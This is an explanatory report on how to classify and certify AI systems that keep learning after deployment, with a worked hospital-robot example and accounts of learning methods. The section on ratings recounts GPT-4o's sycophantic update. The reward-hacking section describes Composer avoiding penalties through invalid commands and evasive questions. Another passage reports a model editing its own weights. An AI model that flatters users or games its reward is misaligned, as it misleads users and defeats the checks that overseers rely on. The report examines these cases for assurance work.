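# Autonomy levels and certification for AI systems that keep learning in use

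## Telling a continually learning system from a static one

A continually learning AI system has learned parts that keep changing after people start to use it. Most AI systems are static. Their developers train and test them, then release them with the learned parts fixed, so the system in use is the one they tested until a new release replaces it. Certification normally applies to one tested form, and a continually learning system moves away from that form a little with every change. Anyone who has to classify or certify such a system must first be able to recognise one, but the definitions used by regulators, standards bodies and researchers give different results for some ordinary products.

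### Weights, training and release

Most current AI systems contain a neural network, a large set of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them bit by bit until inputs produce useful outputs. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 explainer from Transformer, equates learning with this adjustment. When the system is in use, it turns inputs into outputs without changing the weights.

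*Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023), from a US Navy aircraft research centre, describes how a static network is usually developed. Developers train the network on one set of data, test it on data they held back, save it once it performs well enough, and stop changing the weights. Continual learning differs only in the last step, because the weights keep changing after the save in response to incoming data.

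Developers have good reasons to stop updating a model's weights once it is in use. Transformer points out that if a chatbot's weights changed with every user's feedback, malicious users could make it racist, and well-meaning ones would probably erode its original training too (researchers call the loss of old abilities to new learning "catastrophic forgetting"). Customers also want consistency. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, describes the expectation as "If it worked yesterday, it should work today" in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*.

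Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-Cell Learning* that the main drawback of learning after release is the loss of certification, ahead of the computing time required. A released model accumulates a benchmark report, a review by people who tried to make it misbehave, integration tests and sometimes an external sign-off, all of which refer to one exact file. If the weights change, these documents no longer describe the model in use. Liu and colleagues are offering a remedy, so they have some interest in making the problem look large, but the observation itself is hard to dispute.

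### Certification and autonomy

Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, define certification as an independent body's determination that a system complies with regulations, the rules an acknowledged authority sets for safe design and operation. Standards are documents, usually written by panels of experts, that explain how to prove compliance. Fisher and colleagues consider certification more a legal assessment than a scientific one, though it rests on technical evidence such as test results, analyses of what happens when parts fail, and records of how the designers got from requirements to product. In aviation, for example, the maker of a piece of equipment must show that it performs its intended function and introduces no unacceptable hazard. Because this evidence comes from a particular version of a system, it supports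 conclusions about later versions only if the system stays the same or changes in ways that somebody has accounted for.

Fisher and colleagues define a system as autonomous if it makes its own decisions and acts on them without human supervision and control. Autonomy comes in degrees. A person may steer a mobile robot remotely the whole way, or set only the goal and let the robot choose the path. Autonomy also varies in scope, since one vacuum cleaner only avoids furniture while another schedules its own cleaning. For learning systems, it is useful to distinguish autonomy in acting, which is how far the system decides and acts without a human, from autonomy in learning, which is how far it decides without a human what, when and from whom it learns. A system can have one kind without the other, since a robot with frozen weights can drive unsupervised, and a medical program that needs a doctor's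 approval for every recommendation may still retrain itself each night without supervision.

### A delivery robot that learns on site

A hypothetical hospital delivery robot, described here with illustrative figures, carries medicines and laboratory samples between the pharmacy, the laboratory and twelve wards, along corridors shared with patients, visitors and beds. The manufacturer trained the network that detects people and obstacles, which stays fixed in the hospital. Two other parts keep changing. A speed model sets the travel speed, between 0.3 and 1.2 metres per second, based on the corridor, the hour and the sensor readings ahead. A route model estimates how long each corridor takes at each hour, and the robot follows the quickest route.

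After every delivery, the software adjusts both models using the trip time, any emergency stops, corrections ward staff enter on the robot's screen, and the laser scanner's record of how crowded the corridors were. Each of these adjustments to the learned parts is an update, and the state of the system between two updates is a version. At sixty deliveries a day, the robot is 1,800 updates away from the tested version after thirty days.

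Most of those updates will be harmless or helpful. But suppose the robot spends a holiday fortnight on a ward with few visitors, and its speed model raises the speed for one corridor from 0.7 to 1.2 metres per second. On the first afternoon of normal visiting, the robot enters that corridor at the new speed. No component has failed, but the robot is using a version of the speed model that no one has tested.

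### Learned and learning AI

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. Learned AI is trained and put through safety assurance before use, and is static in operation. Learning AI is dynamic in operation because the learning mechanism is part of the system. The distinction depends on whether the algorithm is under the designer's direct control or adapts in the operational environment. The FAA avoided the more common terms "offline" and "online" learning, which readers might take to refer to the internet.

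Safety assurance means all the activities and documents that together justify accepting the risks. For learned AI, the designer can complete it as part of design, and monitoring takes over once the system is in service. Learning AI needs different treatment because, according to the FAA, no one can qualify each version, so "the safety assurance strategy will need to address the learning itself". That means building assurance into the operating environment or the learning process, which the FAA regards as a research topic.

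Suppose the manufacturer's test campaign took three weeks. Working round the clock, the robot produces a new version every 24 minutes on average, so a test team could not repeat the campaign for each one. An assessor can instead examine the rule that turns a trip into an update: how much a single trip can change a speed, which data the rule accepts, and how it handles a faulty scanner reading.

Still, "not possible" is a little too strong in general, because whether someone can check each version depends on how often versions appear and how long a check takes, and designers control both. The roadmap itself allows an aircraft system's designer to record data in service, retrain on them and deploy the result as learned AI, provided each new version goes through safety assurance, which limits how often new versions can be released. A delivery robot that sends its trip data to the manufacturer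 and gets retested models back every quarter is therefore learned AI, although it too improves with experience.

This report separates static from continually learning systems by whether each new version is checked before use. In a static system, the learned parts do not change during use, and a new version replaces the old one only after a fresh check. In a continually learning system, the learned parts change during use, so new versions operate before anyone has separately approved each one.

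### Three other definitions

The international vocabulary standard for AI is ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, first published in July 2022, with a corrected version dated December 2025. It has separate clauses on retraining and autonomy. For continuous learning, *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) relies on a glossary by Estevez Almenzar and colleagues, which defines it as incremental training that takes place on an ongoing basis during the operation phase of the system's life cycle. A certification file that cites ISO should instead take its wording from clause 3 of the standard. The glossary definition specifies only when learning happens. It doesn't cover human supervision, as *Liability regimes* notes, or whether anyone checks the result, which was what mattered to the FAA.

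*Liability regimes* considers it highly unlikely that makers of certified products will enable such learning, because it may substantially change a product's behaviour after certification. It allows a possible exception for adaptation that improves how a system interacts with its users without affecting their safety. On that view, the robot's route model might qualify if every permitted route is safe, but the speed model would not.

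The EU's AI Act uses the term "adaptiveness" instead. Under the Act, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", which *Recital 12* explains as "self-learning capabilities, allowing the system to change while in use". Because of the "may", static systems also count as AI. The recital doesn't mention weights, and lawyers can read "change" broadly. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) includes accumulating memory, adjusting behaviour to feedback, and even in-context learning, where a language model's answers change with the text it is given while its weights stay fixed. This is one group's non-binding interpretation, but under it a large share of today's AI products would count as adaptive.

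*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) takes a theoretical approach. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives observations and rewards, and adjusts its behavior in response. The standard treatment assumes that there is a best way to behave and that the agent can stop learning once it has found it. Abel and colleagues single out the problems where this assumption fails. Informally, they call a problem continual if the best agents never stop learning.

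Making "stop learning" exact takes some machinery. They treat an agent λ as a function from its history h, meaning all its actions and observations so far, to probabilities for its next action. Then they choose a set B of base behaviours. For a neural network, B could contain one behaviour for each possible setting of the weights, and a learning rule picks a member of B after each new experience. The agent can stop learning if, after some history h that can occur, it coincides with a single member b from then on:

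λ(hh′) = b(hh′) for every continuation h′ that can occur.

*Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) restates this as the agent having permanently adopted one behaviour from B, the fixed set of base behaviours. An agent that keeps switching among the members of B and never settles on one is a continual learning agent relative to B. The problem is continual if all the best available agents never settle.

Abel and colleagues' worked example is an environment that switches among several hidden tasks with probability 0.001 at every step, without signalling the switch to the agent. With ten tasks and 250 runs, a learner that kept adjusting at a constant rate earned more reward than one whose rate shrank to zero. Abel and colleagues rightly call this unsurprising, but it suggests a useful question for the hospital, which is whether conditions there keep changing. No fixed set of speeds stays best if wards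 move and visiting hours change. But if the corridors keep the same pattern year after year, some fixed set will do as well as any learner, and the hospital would be taking on the risks of continual learning without any benefit.

The definition is much less help for inspecting a product because of the phrase "relative to B". Abel and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, a problem that is continual for one choice of B stops being continual for another. For example, the robot and its learning rule together are one fixed function of the robot's history, so if B includes that function, the robot has "settled" on its first day. Abel and colleagues reply that any definition involving learning and convergence needs some reference object, and that in practice the network's design and the available computing power narrow the choice. That seems fair, but an assessor still has to write down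 which parts count as capable of changing before applying the definition. They also show that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent ever settles over an unlimited future, whereas a certificate covers a few years.

### Four questions

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, requires a record of "whether and to what extent" an application keeps learning during operation. It also requires a record of the checks on incoming data and an estimate of the damage that wrong learning could do. The definitions above suggest that such a record should cover what changes, when it changes, who starts the change, and whether anyone checks each version before it acts.

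The question of what changes should be answered separately for each component, because one part of a system can stay fixed while another keeps learning. Google's Titans design, as Transformer describes it, attaches a small memory module to a larger language model; the large model stays frozen while the module updates its own weights in real time. An unchanged file also does not prove that the model is unchanged. Liu and colleagues work with models that store each weight as a coarse 4-bit code. A small interval of values around each stored weight rounds to the same code, and they write new knowledge into that interval as a separate add-on. Rounding the updated weights gives exactly the released codes, so an inspector who compared only the released file with the certified one would find no difference. They taught several released models 83 to 99% of a body of real facts this way, and they state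 explicitly that the original validation does not carry over to the updated model.

A test of behaviour can back up the file comparison. *Monitoring AI systems* (2022) counts a system as learning if the same input could produce a different output at another time. For the robot, an engineer could replay a hundred recorded corridor scenes in January and again in March and compare the speeds. Differing outputs don't always indicate learning, since many language models vary their answers at random, and the test may miss a change that only shows in scenes nobody replayed. It is good at identifying systems that their suppliers wrongly believe are static.

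The timing of a change includes both how often updates come and how long they last. A change that disappears at the end of each delivery is less worrying than one that accumulates for months. The change may be started by the manufacturer, the hospital, a member of staff pressing a button, or the system's own software on a trigger that someone wrote long ago. Who starts a change determines who could have stopped a bad update, but not whether the system is continually learning.

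The classification depends on whether a new version is checked before it acts, so an assessor should ask what the check consists of. It must be able to reject an update before the new version takes control. A report that arrives afterwards counts as monitoring. The robot's own software updates its speed and route models after every delivery, the changes last, and nothing checks a new version before it acts. The robot is a continually learning system under every definition above, although it meets Abel and colleagues' definition only if the hospital keeps changing.

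### Hard cases

None of the documents works through the five cases below, so the table applies their wording to them.

| Case | Learned or learning AI? | Ongoing training in the operation phase? | Adaptive in the AI Act's sense? | Never settles on fixed behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model retrained weekly behind a test | Learned | Arguably yes | Probably not | Never settles, if retraining goes on |
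| Language-model agent with frozen weights and lasting memory | Open | No, if only weights count | Yes, on a wide reading | Settled or not, depending on whether memory counts as behaviour or input |
| Controller that tunes its gains | Learning, if it is AI at all | Doubtful | Outside the Act if people wrote all the rules | Depends on whether conditions keep changing |
| Model that adapts within a session, then resets | Learned between sessions | No, if only weights count | Yes, on a wide reading | Depends on what counts as input |
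| Fleet that pools its data | Depends on the check before rollout | Arguably yes | Probably not | Never settles, if pooling goes on |

The model retrained every week is static as long as the test is a real one. The glossary definition still seems to cover it, because training continues in increments throughout the operation phase, so a supplier who follows that definition will tick "continuous learning" for a system the FAA would class as learned AI. Classification is harder when no person has to approve the update. Goodman and colleagues built an image classifier with two sets of weights, a reserved set and an active set that learns from incoming data. The active set replaces the reserved one only if it meets safety and performance standards and the reserved set either fails them or, where the operator has chosen to maximise performance, performs worse. A human supervisor must also approve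 the replacement, but the operator can switch that requirement off, leaving an automatic test as the only check before the new weights are used. Whether the system is still static then depends on whether the certifying body has accepted that test as the approval. If nobody has asked the certifying body, it is safer to treat the system as not static.

Sources disagree most about language-model agents with memory. In these programs, a language model plans and carries out tasks with tools. Its weights are frozen, but the program saves notes on past tasks and feeds them back to the model later. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* defines continual learning as weights getting updated from deployment, which excludes such agents. Transformer likewise denies that a model with a database of notes can really learn from its mistakes. But *Learning on the Job*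 (2026) has both "continual learning" and "frozen-weights agents" in its title. Its results also suggest that notes help. If each 1 in the results stands for a success, Mistral Large succeeded in 2 of 92 attempts on tasks 55 to 77 without stored memories and 22 of 92 with them, while Claude Sonnet 5 went from 13 successes to 19.

For certification, an agent with frozen weights is a continually learning system if it can use stored notes that no one has checked, whether or not this is called "learning". Its stored memory counts as a learned part. If unreviewed notes from Monday change what the agent does on Tuesday, the version running on Tuesday has not been approved. The agent becomes static if notes have to pass a check before it can use them. The FAA's text does not settle this case, because the algorithm stays fixed while the system as a whole adapts in its operating environment.

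A controller's gain sets how strongly it reacts to an error. The robot's wheel controller compares the target speed with the actual speed and corrects the difference, and it needs a higher gain when the robot is loaded than when it is empty. A tuner that raises the gain under load makes the same input produce a different output, so the behavioural test flags it. But the AI Act excludes systems that run only on rules written by people, so if engineers wrote the tuning rule, the tuner may not be an AI system in the legal sense. A tuner that fits a model to driving data is harder to exclude. Both tuners are continually learning as the term is used here, because control settings count as learned parts when experience sets them. They are also the mildest examples, because they have a small set of possible versions. If the gain can only move between 0.8 and 1.4 (again an illustrative range), engineers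 can test the whole range before release. That mostly answers the objection that no one can qualify each version, although a controller that is stable at every fixed gain can still become unstable while the gain is changing.

A model that adapts within a session and then resets starts every session as the version that was tested. Testers can therefore run whole sessions, including the adaptation, and it is reasonable to call the system static from one session to the next. The shorter the session, the more reasonable this is. The delivery robot, for example, might estimate how slippery the floor is on each ten-minute trip and discard the estimate at the charging dock, so a test can cover thousands of sessions. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay considers a model that holds six months of work experience in its context, the text it can take in at once. Such a model resets so rarely that it should be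 treated like a system with lasting memory.

Whether a fleet counts as static or continually learning depends on what the certificate covers. Suppose two hundred robots in fifteen hospitals send their trip data to the manufacturer, who trains one new speed model on all of it and sends it back. No robot learns on board. If the manufacturer tests each new model before rollout, every robot is static, however the glossary definition classifies the fleet. If the new model goes out each night untested, the fleet is continually learning, and one bad update reaches all fifteen hospitals by morning. Even with testing, a robot's behaviour in one hospital depends on data from the others, so a check on fleet averages could pass a model that is worse at that hospital. If each robot also trains locally between nightly merges, two hundred different versions are in use on any given afternoon, and a test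 of the merged model covers none of them.

### General-purpose models in late 2026

As of late November 2026, no widely used general-purpose model appears to change its own weights in use. An October 2026 opinion column in Mint, the Indian business newspaper, says that released models have static weights and that all safety evaluation therefore happens before release. It predicts that laboratories will sooner or later ship models that learn in use. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a commentary of 27 November, describes large language models as "normally trained and then frozen". The two accounts agree, but both come from observers, not from the laboratories that make the models. Many of these products do keep memories of their users, so "frozen" applies only to the weights.

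Downes was commenting on research that goes further, a preprint of 16 November by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors in which an open model with 27 billion weights edited some of its own weights. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the model received its weights, a set of graded answers to practice maths problems, and a programming workspace with the training tools switched off. It could test an edit up to twenty times before submitting or withdrawing it. Three of the eight sessions reported for the main protocol ended in a submitted edit, the best of which raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions of the model made no edit or broke themselves, and The Rio Times found no independent replication. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Fan, Liu and their co-authors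 want a person to approve every model that comes out of such a process. With that approval, even a self-editing model would count as a static system that gets frequent new releases.

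## Tracing how feedback from tutors, environments and sensors enters the learning

A continually learning system changes because its software turns events in use into new weights. At the hospital, the event may be a correction from a nurse, a slow trip, or a scan of an empty corridor. Most learning methods then apply some version of the same step:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the weights, and L is the loss, a number that grows with the distance between what the system did and what the feedback called for. The gradient ∇L lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly, so subtracting it moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate η sets the size of the move.

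Tutors, environments and sensors differ in how they contribute to the loss. A tutor supplies an answer or a judgement. The environment supplies only the consequences of the system's actions, and sensors supply measurements from which the software must build its own targets.

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, propose a similar division based on cognitive science. They call learning from observation System A and learning from action System B. A controller, System M, determines when each one learns and from which data. System A handles sensor streams, and System B handles feedback from the environment. Learning from a tutor uses both systems rather than a separate one, because imitation alternates between watching and trying.

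### Corrections

The simplest tutor states the right answer. Suppose the robot's speed model stores one preferred speed v for a corridor, and a nurse enters a different speed y. With the loss ½(y − v)², the gradient is v − y, and the update becomes

v_new = v + η(y − v)

When a nurse asks the robot to change speed, it closes a fixed fraction, η, of the gap between its current speed, v, and the requested speed, y. If v is 1.0 metres per second, y is 0.6 and η is 0.1 (all illustrative), the new speed is 0.96, and the nurse may well conclude that the robot ignored her.

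In a neural network, the output f_θ(x) depends on the input x and on weights that many inputs share. The same loss gives the update θ_new = θ_old + η (y − f_θ(x)) ∇f_θ(x), where the last factor measures how strongly each weight affects this output. Because the weights are shared, a correction for the corridor outside the children's ward also changes the speed in any corridor that produces similar inputs. This is useful if the corridors really are alike, but the nurse cannot see it happen.

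A correction can be right and still teach the software the wrong thing. The nurse may have entered a speed of 0.6 because a patient on crutches was in the way, while the software links that speed to the corridor and the time of day. To guard against this, the software can store each correction with the scene, the time, the tutor and the software version in use. An engineer can then replay recorded scenes after the update to see which other speeds changed.

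### Demonstrations

A tutor can also demonstrate the behaviour. For example, a porter drives the robot by joystick for a week, and the developers train a network to predict the porter's action from the sensor readings. The update rule is the same as for corrections, with the porter's action as the answer y.

The weakness of this approach is that the porter drives well. The recordings contain few scenes in which the robot is too close to a wall or stuck behind a bed, so the network has little to go on when it gets into one. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how much this can cost. Let ε be the chance that the learner errs in a situation the expert would have met, and T the number of steps in a task. If J is the total cost of a way of behaving, π the learner's behaviour and π* the expert's,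 then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

One factor of T comes from the T chances to make a first mistake. The other arises because a learner that has left the expert's path may keep making mistakes for the rest of the task. The bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the number of mistakes does grow this fast. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts a sequence from its own previous outputs, and the expected number of mistakes is T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)]/(4ε) + 1/2. For an error rate of 1% and a sequence of 100 steps, that is about 29 mistakes, compared with one if mistakes did not lead to more mistakes.

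Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the developers train a first learner on the recordings.
2. The learner performs the task, sometimes with the expert taking over at random moments. The software records every state the learner gets into.
3. The expert goes through those states and says what he would have done in each.
4. The developers add these answers to all the earlier data and train a new learner on the whole set.
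5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the learner that does best on a validation test.

In the hospital, the robot would drive and the porter would mark afterwards where he would have slowed down. The data now include the robot's own mistakes along with the way out of them. Ross and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, one of the learners satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1)

Here ε_N is the average error of the best single policy over all the states that the successive learners visited, and O(1) is a term that does not grow with T. The quantity u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows in proportion to T instead of T². The number of training rounds needed is roughly proportional to uT, so a large u also lengthens training.

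For safety work, u matters more than the rest of the formula. It is small when a robot can recover from a mistake, as when it drifts towards a wall, and large when it can't, as when it knocks over a patient. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that u can grow with T in the worst case, which removes the advantage. DAgger also needs the half-trained learner to act, because that shows which states it gets into. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where a crash does no harm. A hospital would want to run the training rounds in a simulator or in an empty corridor at night.

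The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, roughly one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, which neural networks don't have. The method itself is more flexible. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), any "no-regret" learning rule, meaning one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight, can replace retraining on the whole dataset. The paper adds that developers of complex policies often use gradient descent on each new batch. For a deep network, then, DAgger is a sensible procedure with good theoretical motivation, but a certification file shouldn't cite the theorem as a guarantee.

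Demonstrations raise a further problem when tutor and learner have different bodies. Someone has to translate a person's leg and arm movements into motor commands, a problem Dupoux and colleagues call retargeting. Robotics teams mostly avoid it by having people steer the robot directly, as the porter does with the joystick, but this limits how many new skills they can add.

### Preferences and ratings

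Often a tutor can't name the right speed but can tell which of two trips was better. The usual way to learn from such comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a score r and assumes that the probability of a tutor preferring A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability P of 50% that the tutor picks A, and a one-point lead for A gives 73%. When the tutor picks A, the loss is −log P. A gradient step with learning rate η then raises r(A) and lowers r(B) by η(1 − P) each, so the scores move more when the choice was less expected. In practice, a neural network computes the scores, and a further round of training adjusts the system towards behaviour that scores highly.

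The model puts all tutors on one scale. If seven nurses in ten prefer the slower trip and the other three are the ones who wait for urgent samples, the model scores the slower trip 0.85 points higher. It doesn't record why the nurses disagreed. A single comparison also can't show whether the faster trip was slightly annoying or frightening.

Ratings can also measure something other than what the developer wants. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early assessment was that this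 signal and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company's first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI trained, evaluated and released a new version, so in the terms used here GPT-4o was a static system whose fresh check missed a fault, not a system learning in use. The way the check failed is still relevant to continually learning systems. The evaluations on prepared test sets looked good, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal that had just been used in training, so they were poorly suited to revealing a model that had become too good at collecting thumbs-ups. The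 only warning came from some expert testers, who said the behaviour "felt" slightly off, and OpenAI released the update anyway. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and on Monday the company began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

When a system learns from ratings, the check on each update has to include a measure that the ratings did not influence. For the robot, this could be the distance it keeps from people, measured by a ceiling camera that is not used for learning. OpenAI also had an intact earlier version to return to, but a system that updates after every trip has one only if somebody has saved it.

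### A model as its own tutor

Language models can write their own training material. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built a system called SEAL that does this. The model reads a context C, such as an encyclopedia passage, and writes a "self-edit" SE. For a passage, the self-edit is a list of statements that follow from it. The software then trains the model on its own text:

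θ′ = SFT(θ, SE)

SFT is supervised fine-tuning, ordinary gradient steps that make the model more likely to produce the given text. The updated model θ′ answers questions about the passage without seeing it. If it does better than before, the self-edit earns a reward of 1, otherwise 0, and a second, outer loop of training makes the rewarded kind of self-edit more likely. (For the passages, only the best self-edit in each sample earned the reward.)

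Zweiger and colleagues tested SEAL on a model with 7 billion weights, using passages from SQuAD, a standard set of reading questions. Before any training, the model answered 32.7% of the questions without seeing the passage. Training on the raw passage raised this to only 33.5%, while training on notes the model wrote itself raised it to 39.7%. After the outer loop had improved the model's note-taking, training on its notes gave 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% from notes written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. When the model learned 200 passages together, SEAL reached 43.8%.

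The other experiment used ARC, a collection of visual puzzles with a few worked examples each. Each self-edit specified how to rotate, flip or otherwise vary the examples and how fast the model should learn from them. A model with one billion weights succeeded in 72.5% of attempts with SEAL, 20% with self-edits it had not been trained to write, and none without adaptation. The researchers used only eight evaluation puzzles, chosen because the model could solve them under the best known settings, and tried five self-edits on each, so 72.5% means 29 successes in 40 attempts.

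SEAL also forgets earlier material as it is updated. Zweiger and colleagues gave it a series of passages, updated its weights after each one, and retested it on all the passages so far. Accuracy on the earlier passages declined gradually as updates accumulated but did not collapse. They had not added any protection against forgetting, so the result is a baseline that better methods may improve on.

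SEAL relies partly on outside feedback. Every passage came with externally supplied questions and correct answers, which determined which self-edits earned a reward. Zweiger and colleagues point out that methods in which a model evaluates its own work are limited by how well it can do so. They then suggest that the model could also generate the questions, which would let it use text that has none attached. That would remove the only part of the loop outside the model's control, and an assessor should treat the resulting system as a different one.

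Self-edits are also easier to assess when their contents are restricted. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit as any executable procedure by which a system modifies itself, which could include collecting new data or rewriting the software around the model. SEAL allows only training data and a few training settings, applied by a fixed update routine. An assessor can examine that routine once and test the permitted range of settings, but no finite set of tests can cover arbitrary code.

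Commercial developers use milder forms of self-tutoring. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trained its Composer 2.5 coding model partly on the model's own output. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), the developers find a point where the model went wrong, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist, and insert a short hint there. They then train the model to respond without the hint as it did with it. The new information comes from the hint, so an assessor trying to identify the tutor should ask who or what writes the hints.

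### Rewards from the environment

When the robot finishes a trip in four minutes, nobody has told it which speed would have been right. It has only a result. From such results, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy π, the rule that picks an action in each state, to raise the expected total reward. Dupoux and colleagues write the goal as

J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]

where s_t and a_t are the state and the action at step t, and r is the reward for that action in that state. The discount γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less, the sum runs over the steps of a task, and E means the average over many tasks.

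Cursor has published two accounts of doing this with live users, and every figure in them is the company's own claim. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. The path from event to weights starts when a user accepts or rejects a suggestion. In Jain's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

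0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. The reward thus contains a policy decision, that one useful suggestion is worth three interruptions, and the model learns to apply it without anyone programming a threshold. The weights then change according to the policy gradient:

θ_new = θ_old + η R(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s, θ_old)

Here π(a | s, θ) is the probability that the model takes action a in state s, R(s, a) is the reward that followed, and the gradient points in the direction that makes the action more likely. A positive reward moves the weights in that direction, and a negative one moves them in the opposite direction. The sign is plus because the goal is to increase the reward.

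The rule uses rewards only for actions the model took, so it gives no information about the alternatives. When Tab shows nothing, Cursor never finds out whether the user would have accepted a suggestion. A robot that always drives a corridor at 1.0 metres per second gets no feedback on driving it at 0.7. The learner has to try actions at random to fill these gaps, which carries little risk for a code suggestion but more for a vehicle moving among patients.

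The formula also holds only for actions sampled from the current policy. After an update, the old data come from the previous version, so Cursor releases the new version to users to collect fresh data. Jain puts this cycle at 1.5 to 2 hours. The learning method therefore creates pressure to release versions quickly, since a three-week test campaign between updates would leave it working from stale data.

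Jain reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01), and the gain is almost entirely a reduction in interruptions. The reward favoured this outcome, and a different reward would have produced a different product. GitHub, whose Copilot offers similar suggestions, explains in *The road to better completions* that focusing heavily on acceptance rate can favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also counts how many of the accepted characters stay in the code.

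In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor was applying a similar approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Each cycle collects billions of tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) from user interactions, converts users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison between groups of users, the method raised the share of edits that stayed in the code by 2.28%, lowered the share of dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%, and cut waiting time by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to tell how reliable the two smaller effects are.

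Composer's updates go through automatic tests before release, and Cursor deploys a version only if it shows no significant regression. By that description, Composer is a static system with several releases a day, provided the tests are good enough to count as a fresh check. Jain describes no such step for Tab. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, from the open-source project RLinf, describes a coding model that is updated from users' accept and reject decisions and returned directly to those same users. A comparison test takes place only at the end, before wider deployment, so the system is continually learning for the first group but static for everyone else. That test measures whether the acceptance rate went up, which is what the training optimised.

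### Reward hacking

A system hacks its reward when it scores well without doing what the reward was supposed to measure. The system does not need to intend this, because the update rule strengthens whatever behavior came before a high reward.

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in which Composer, Cursor's model, learned to avoid penalties during training. The model uses tools, for example to read a file, by writing a command in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid commands. When the model was likely to fail a task, an invalid command therefore let it avoid the negative reward that a real attempt would probably bring, and invalid commands became more common on such tasks. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. In the other case, part of the reward depended on the model's edits, so the model could avoid a penalty by asking the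 user a question instead of attempting a risky edit. Questions are sometimes the right response, but the reward did not limit them, and the share of responses containing an edit fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward formula.

The first case has a counterpart in the hospital. Suppose the robot's software drops every trip that staff abort, because an incomplete trip has no valid duration. Speeds that lead to aborted trips then carry no penalty, so the speed model keeps them. An assessor can look for this kind of gap by checking which events the software discards before learning.

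Jackson and colleagues argue that live learning is riskier than simulation because a model can exploit every step from data collection to reward, but safer because real users notice when the work isn't done, so each hack in effect becomes a bug report. In a simulator, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. The argument has some merit, and Cursor's later experience with simulation fits it. The Indian Express reports that the company warned that Composer 2.5 was more prone to reward hacking because of its synthetic training tasks.

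The argument depends on a condition that Jackson and colleagues state: "If our reward truly captures what users want". GPT-4o's users liked the sycophantic version when they tried it. Programmers can run code and see that it fails, but someone who receives flattering advice may not discover the problem for months, if ever. Even users who notice do so only after the version has acted. A bug report is an acceptable way to learn about broken commands in a code editor. If the equivalent in a hospital is an incident form about an injured visitor, the developers need to find the hack earlier, by testing the reward on cases where they already know which behaviour is right.

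### Learning from the sensor stream

The robot's scanner produces data all day, and nobody labels them. In self-supervised learning, the software hides part of the data and trains the model to predict it from the rest. Dupoux and colleagues describe this with a task generator G, which splits a raw sample x into an input and a target:

(x_in, x_tar) = G(x)

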